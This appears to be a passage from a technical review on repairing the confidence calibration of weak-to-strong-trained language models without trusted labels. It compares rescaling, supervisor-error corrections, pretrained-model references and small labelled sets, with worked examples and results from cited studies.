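JEV's own confidence was also less reliable on some material. Its error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On general responses with no reference text, it agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its AUROC there was 0.50, so no threshold or fixed share could have selected the right cases to escalate. In a live test on two new sets of comparisons, thresholds were set using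 100 labelled pairs from each, giving 0.95 and 0.99. The system then matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to escalate 74% of the cases.

A threshold chosen from labelled cases is reliable for later cases only if they resemble the labelled ones and the labels are correct. If the labels came from the weak supervisor, the same procedures would guarantee only agreement with that supervisor. In the twenty-question example, a threshold that accepted exactly the 18 answers matching the supervisor's would appear to have an error rate of zero, although four of those answers are wrong.

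## Can calibration be repaired without trustworthy labels?

The sharpening is easy to undo because the confidence loss follows a known formula. But undoing it only recovers the supervisor's probability, and a useful student is right more often than that probability implies. To measure how much more often, a developer needs either true labels or an assumption about how the student's errors relate to another model's. Weak-to-strong training tends to break those assumptions, so a few hundred trusted labels usually improve calibration more than a clever method that uses none.

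### What rescaling can recover

At α = 0.75, the ideal report f is 0.25q + 0.75 when the hardened label is 1 and 0.25q when it is 0, where q is the weak label. Both increase linearly with q, so they preserve its ranking on each side of the threshold. Inverting them gives q = 4f − 3 on the upper side and q = 4f on the lower side.

A single temperature can't reverse these lines, because different points need different temperatures. Returning 0.925 to 0.7 requires a temperature of about 3.0, while returning 0.975 to 0.9 requires about 1.7. A weak label of 0.5 becomes 0.875, and no finite temperature can return that to 0.5.

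Two other standard methods are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can follow any curve that preserves the ranking. Suppose the weak labels 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are calibrated and equally common, and the student answers "yes" each time. With unlimited true labels, the methods give:

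| True rate | Report | Best temperature (2.7) | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Direct inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.925 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0.225 | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |

The best temperature removes a little over half of the error but leaves the student overconfident on the hardest inputs and underconfident on the easiest. Platt scaling does nearly as well as isotonic regression here if it is applied to the confidence in the chosen answer, so that "yes" and "no" answers shift in opposite directions.

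Direct inversion is the only one of the four that needs no labels. It has a precedent in focal loss, where Sumit and colleagues mention that a closed-form transformation recovers the class probabilities. But direct inversion recovers the weak label, which is the right answer only if the student has no information that its supervisor lacks. If the weak label is 0.7 and the student overrides it with an output of 0.175, inversion returns 0.7 and so restores the supervisor's answer. Inverting every output would therefore lose the accuracy that the confidence loss was meant to gain.

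Inversion also multiplies any error in the student's report by four. A student that has moved only halfway from 0.7 to the ideal report of 0.925 reports about 0.81, which inverts to 0.25 instead of 0.7.

Isotonic regression is fitted to outcomes, so it can estimate that the student is more accurate than its supervisor. But it can't reverse the ranking of the student's confidence reports. In the twenty-question example, the student was right more often when it disagreed with its supervisor than when it agreed. The ideal reports are less confident in disagreements, so isotonic regression could only merge the two groups by giving them the same confidence.

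### Why weak labels are a poor substitute

Fitting to weak labels instead of scarce true ones makes the student's confidence match how often it agrees with its supervisor. Suppose the student is right 95% of the time and the supervisor 70%, with independent errors. By the arithmetic used earlier for randomly wrong test labels, they agree 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3).

A student with a confidence of 0.925 is underconfident by only 2.5 points. Recalibrating it against the supervisor's answers would lower its confidence to 0.68, which is 27 points too low. Soft labels would make the error larger. If every weak label is 0.7 or 0.3, the supervisor gives the student's answers an average probability of 0.57.

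Errors that the student shares with its supervisor have the opposite effect. In the twenty-question example, the student agrees with its supervisor on 90% of questions but is right on only 80%, so the same procedure would make it overconfident by 10 points.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, measured this kind of harm. They trained classifiers on four tabular datasets and recalibrated them using labels from two to four simulated annotators who made random mistakes. Recalibrating to the average of the annotators' labels increased true ECE in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and recalibration method. On one dataset, temperature scaling raised true ECE from 0.064 to 0.153.

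*LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to calibration labels that contradict the model's own score. This makes sense when the model is trustworthy and a few labels are wrong, but when the student is overconfident, it discounts the evidence of overconfidence. If the contradicting labels had no weight, every remaining label would match the student's prediction, and the calibrated confidence would be 1. The paper adds a more cautious fallback for cases where many labels appear to contradict the model.

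### Correcting for the supervisor's error rate

If the supervisor's accuracy s is known and the errors are independent, one can solve for the student's accuracy a from their rate of agreement A:

a = (A + s − 1) / (2s − 1)

With A = 0.68 and s = 0.7, this gives 0.95. Hanada and Futami use a more general version, with separate error rates for true "yes" and true "no" cases. In their experiments, this version lowered true ECE in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 0.066 to 0.008. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a related correction to choose a temperature when the noise level is known or estimated.

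The error rates are usually unknown too. Hanada and Futami estimate them from the pattern of agreement among three annotators, or among two if the model's scores divide the cases into groups with different shares of "yes". One annotator is not enough, so a developer could train several weak supervisors, but the method also requires their errors to be independent given the true answer. Models with similar pretraining probably share too many mistakes for that.

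*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) extends the idea to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. One of its settings uses two sets of unlabelled examples, with a known and different share of true "yes" cases in each. Comparing the model's scores on the two sets shows how it scores true "yes" and true "no" cases, even though no one knows which examples are which.

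A weak supervisor could supply such piles. Suppose half of all cases are "yes", and the supervisor sorts them into a "yes" pile that is 70% "yes" and a "no" pile that is 30% "yes". The student from the 0.68 example answers "yes" on 68% of the first pile and 32% of the second. The share of true "yes" cases it recognizes is then

(0.7 × 0.68 − 0.3 × 0.32) / 0.4 = 0.95

Their algorithm finds the subgroup and score range where the corrected error is largest, shifts the predictions there by a small step, and repeats until no large error remains. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows with the inverse fourth power of the target error, so halving the error takes up to 16 times as many. In tests on tabular, image and text data, the corrected estimates mostly tracked those from true labels, and recalibration often helped even models trained on true labels. Platt scaling with the same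 correction often gave the lowest ECE.

Futami and Ishida made their weak data from datasets with true labels, so they could supply the right proportions. The estimates were less accurate when each positive example came with a probability that another model had estimated, which is closer to a weak supervisor's soft labels.

The main obstacle is that the formula above assumes the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's, but a weak-to-strong student learned from that supervisor. The formula returns more than 100% whenever agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, and Burns and colleagues often found agreement that high after plain finetuning. The confidence loss lowers agreement, so the formula may return a believable number, which can still be wrong. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the supervisor 70%. With independent errors, both are wrong on 6% of cases and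 the formula gives 80%. If both are wrong on 10%, agreement rises from 62% to 70% and the formula gives 100%.

Difficulty alone can produce this overlap. A question that is hard for the supervisor is often hard for the student, even if neither has learned from the other.

### Borrowing confidence from the pretrained model

A second group of methods takes the student's confidence from a less accurate but better calibrated model. Pretrained language models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before further training makes them overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model's calibration to fit a temperature without labels. Its method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), picks the temperature that brings the finetuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained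 model's, using only questions where both models give the same answer.

The temperature must be fitted only on questions where the two models agree, because the pretrained model's confidence refers to its own answer. On a yes/no question where they disagree, the pretrained model gives the finetuned model's answer a probability below 0.5, so the best temperature for that question is infinite. Including such questions raises the fitted temperature and makes the finetuned model underconfident.

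On a broad set of exam questions, DACA cut the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, while temperature scaling with true labels cut it to 0.097. The labelled baseline was at a disadvantage because it fitted a separate temperature for each of 57 subjects, with only about 27 labelled questions per subject. DACA also works across model families. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

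Matching confidence on answers where two models agree can also leave the student underconfident, because those answers are right more often than either model's answers in general. In the earlier example with independent errors, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student 80%, but when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. With the calibrated supervisor as the reference, DACA would match the student's confidence on those cases to the supervisor's 0.7.

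| | Agreements (62%) | Disagreements (38%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's true accuracy | 0.90 | 0.63 | |
| Report at α = 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 0.087 |
| After DACA (temperature 3.0) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.127 |
| Temperature fitted to all cases (6.2) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.214 |

DACA does much better than fitting to every case, but it still leaves this student worse calibrated than no adjustment would. The effect was probably smaller when Luo and colleagues paired a model with its own pretrained version, since the two share most of their knowledge and errors.

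The pretrained version of the strong student is a more natural reference than the supervisor, because it has never seen the weak labels. Its calibration still needs checking for each kind of task. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested.

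Their own method replaces true labels with the model's agreement with itself. It samples two answers to each question and learns how often the two match at each confidence level. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, this cut average ECE from 0.197 to between 0.07 and 0.08. It wouldn't help a student that answers yes/no questions directly from its output probability. If that probability is 0.925, a second sample repeats the answer 92.5% of the time, so the method would treat the probability as calibrated even if the confidence loss had distorted it.

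### Looking for contradictions with a calibrated reference

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, offer a guarantee that DACA lacks. They compare two models' predictions on unlabelled data and check whether any set of true answers could make both calibrated. If none could, and the reference is known to be calibrated, the other model must be miscalibrated. In their example, a calibrated reference always predicts 50%, while the other model predicts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half. The second model's average is 40%, so it must be miscalibrated.

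The method then makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. Under the Brier score, it adds 10 percentage points to each prediction, giving 20% and 80%. Kong and colleagues prove that this improves the expected score by at least the squared size of the change, here 0.01, whatever the true answers are. They also prove that improvement can be guaranteed only when there is a contradiction. If the reference is miscalibrated, the guarantee shrinks and can disappear.

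They tested the method on three 8-billion-parameter models, using the pretrained version of each as the reference. The table gives ECE on exam questions (MMLU-Redux) and commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA).

| Model and test | Before | DACA | Contradiction method | Temperature with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, exam | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1, exam | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
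| Ministral-3, exam | 0.166 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, commonsense | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| LLaMA-3.1, commonsense | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3, commonsense | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

Neither label-free method is reliably better. Kong and colleagues attribute the weaker LLaMA results to a reference that made many low-confidence predictions and so carried less information. In the last row, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.111 even with 9,741 labelled questions.

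With a well-calibrated weak supervisor as the reference, the method can correct overconfidence when the student agrees with the supervisor, but can miss it once the student starts to disagree. If the student reports 0.925 on every input with a weak label of 0.7, the method correctly lowers the report to 0.7. But if the student answers "yes" on a share r of the inputs with weak label q, its ideal reports average 0.25q + 0.75r, which equals q whenever r = q. The average therefore matches the weak label of 0.7 whether the student answers "yes" on a random 70% of these inputs or on exactly the right 70%. In both cases, the method leaves the reports for "yes" answers at 0.925, although the student that chooses at random is overconfident.

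In the example with independent errors, the student answers "yes" on 62% of the inputs labelled 0.7, and its reports average 0.64. The method adds 0.06 to each report, which raises those for "yes" answers from 0.925 to 0.985 and those for "no" answers from 0.175 to 0.235. The true rates of "yes" in these two groups are 0.90 and 0.37. The Brier score improves by the guaranteed 0.0036, but ECE rises from 0.087 to 0.101, because the correction moves reports away from the true rate on the 62% of inputs where the models agree and closer to it only where they disagree.

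### Changing the training instead

A smaller α reduces the distortion at its source. In the same example, α = 0.5 gives reports of 0.85 for agreements and 0.65 for disagreements, close to the true 0.90 and 0.63, and ECE falls from 0.087 to 0.040. Both answers remain self-consistent at α = 0.5, so under the idealized loss the student could still overrule its supervisor. Real students might lose accuracy, though, because α = 0.75 was chosen by tuning for accuracy.

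Letting α decay towards zero late in training is riskier, because it reverses the warm-up. Once α falls below 0.29, for example, a student can no longer keep disagreeing with a weak label of 0.7. The decay would have to stop early, or training would have to end before the student relearned the supervisor's mistakes.

Label smoothing replaces the hardened targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. With α = 0.75, this lowers the two reported confidences in the example to 0.85 and 0.75. Both fall by the same amount, so they remain 0.10 apart although the true accuracies differ by 0.27. A smaller α keeps more of the information in the weak labels. Smoothing can also make later repairs harder. In the self-training loop of Sumit and colleagues, it was the only remedy for which temperatures fitted without labels did clearly worse than those fitted with labels (ECE of 0.102 against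 0.081, with one seed).

A developer could also let the sharpened student make the decisions and take the probabilities from elsewhere. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary finetuned models in *BaseCal*. The finetuned model writes the answer, and the pretrained version scores it by the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. To avoid running both models, they also trained a small linear layer that approximates the pretrained model's internal state from the finetuned model's.

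For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring answers with the pretrained model cut ECE on trivia questions from 0.173 to 0.031. On the harder SQuAD questions, ECE fell only from 0.526 to 0.296, while a temperature fitted on labels reached 0.091. Taking confidence from a separate model would suit a weak-to-strong student, because recalibrating the probabilities could not change the student's answers. The pretrained model can also assign a student's answer a probability below 0.5, which would be a good reason to send that case to a reviewer.

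### How many trusted labels are enough?

A simple recalibration needs fewer labels than finetuning. With n labelled cases and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a student that is right 80% of the time, this error is 4 percentage points with 100 labels, 2 with 400 and 1 with 1,600.

Labels are more useful if the developer divides them between examples where the student agrees with the supervisor and examples where it disagrees. In the example with independent errors, 100 labels in each group would estimate the student's accuracy with a standard error of 3.0 points for agreements and 4.8 points for disagreements. Replacing the student's confidence with the measured accuracy of each group would reduce ECE from 0.087 to an expected value of about 0.03. This would work better than any of the label-free repairs worked through above for this student.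 However, the student would then have only two confidence levels, so any finer ranking within each group would be lost.

A finer curve takes more labels. Estimating accuracy to within a standard error of 5 points in each of ten confidence bins takes 64 labels per bin at 80% accuracy and 84 at 70%, or 640 to 840 in total. These figures roughly match the experimental results. With 400 labelled questions per dataset, the supervised baseline of Zollo and colleagues reached an average ECE of 0.051, though it first used half of the labels to learn a better confidence score. Even choosing a reference model takes some labels. In eight of nine settings, Kong and colleagues needed about 50 to 200 labels to confirm that the pretrained model was the better calibrated of the two. In the ninth, they needed 750.

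On questions where people really disagree, majority votes are the wrong labels to collect. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proves that majority-vote labels lead temperature scaling to choose temperatures that are too low, because a majority vote records a 70–30 split the same way as a unanimous answer. Labeling each example with one person's answer was enough to match calibration on the full distribution of answers. The choice of labels matters most for reward models.

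Collecting more trusted labels doesn't remove the bias caused by mistakes in them. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a student that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 77% of the time. Beyond about 180 labels, this 3-point bias is larger than the standard error, so checking the existing labels is more useful than collecting new ones.

Trusted labels are easiest to get for questions that people can check, while weak-to-strong training is meant for questions they can't. If a student is right on 90% of the checkable questions and 70% of the others, and its confidence is 92.5% on both, recalibrating on the checkable questions lowers its confidence to 90% on both. The student is then still overconfident by 20 percentage points on the questions that people can't check.
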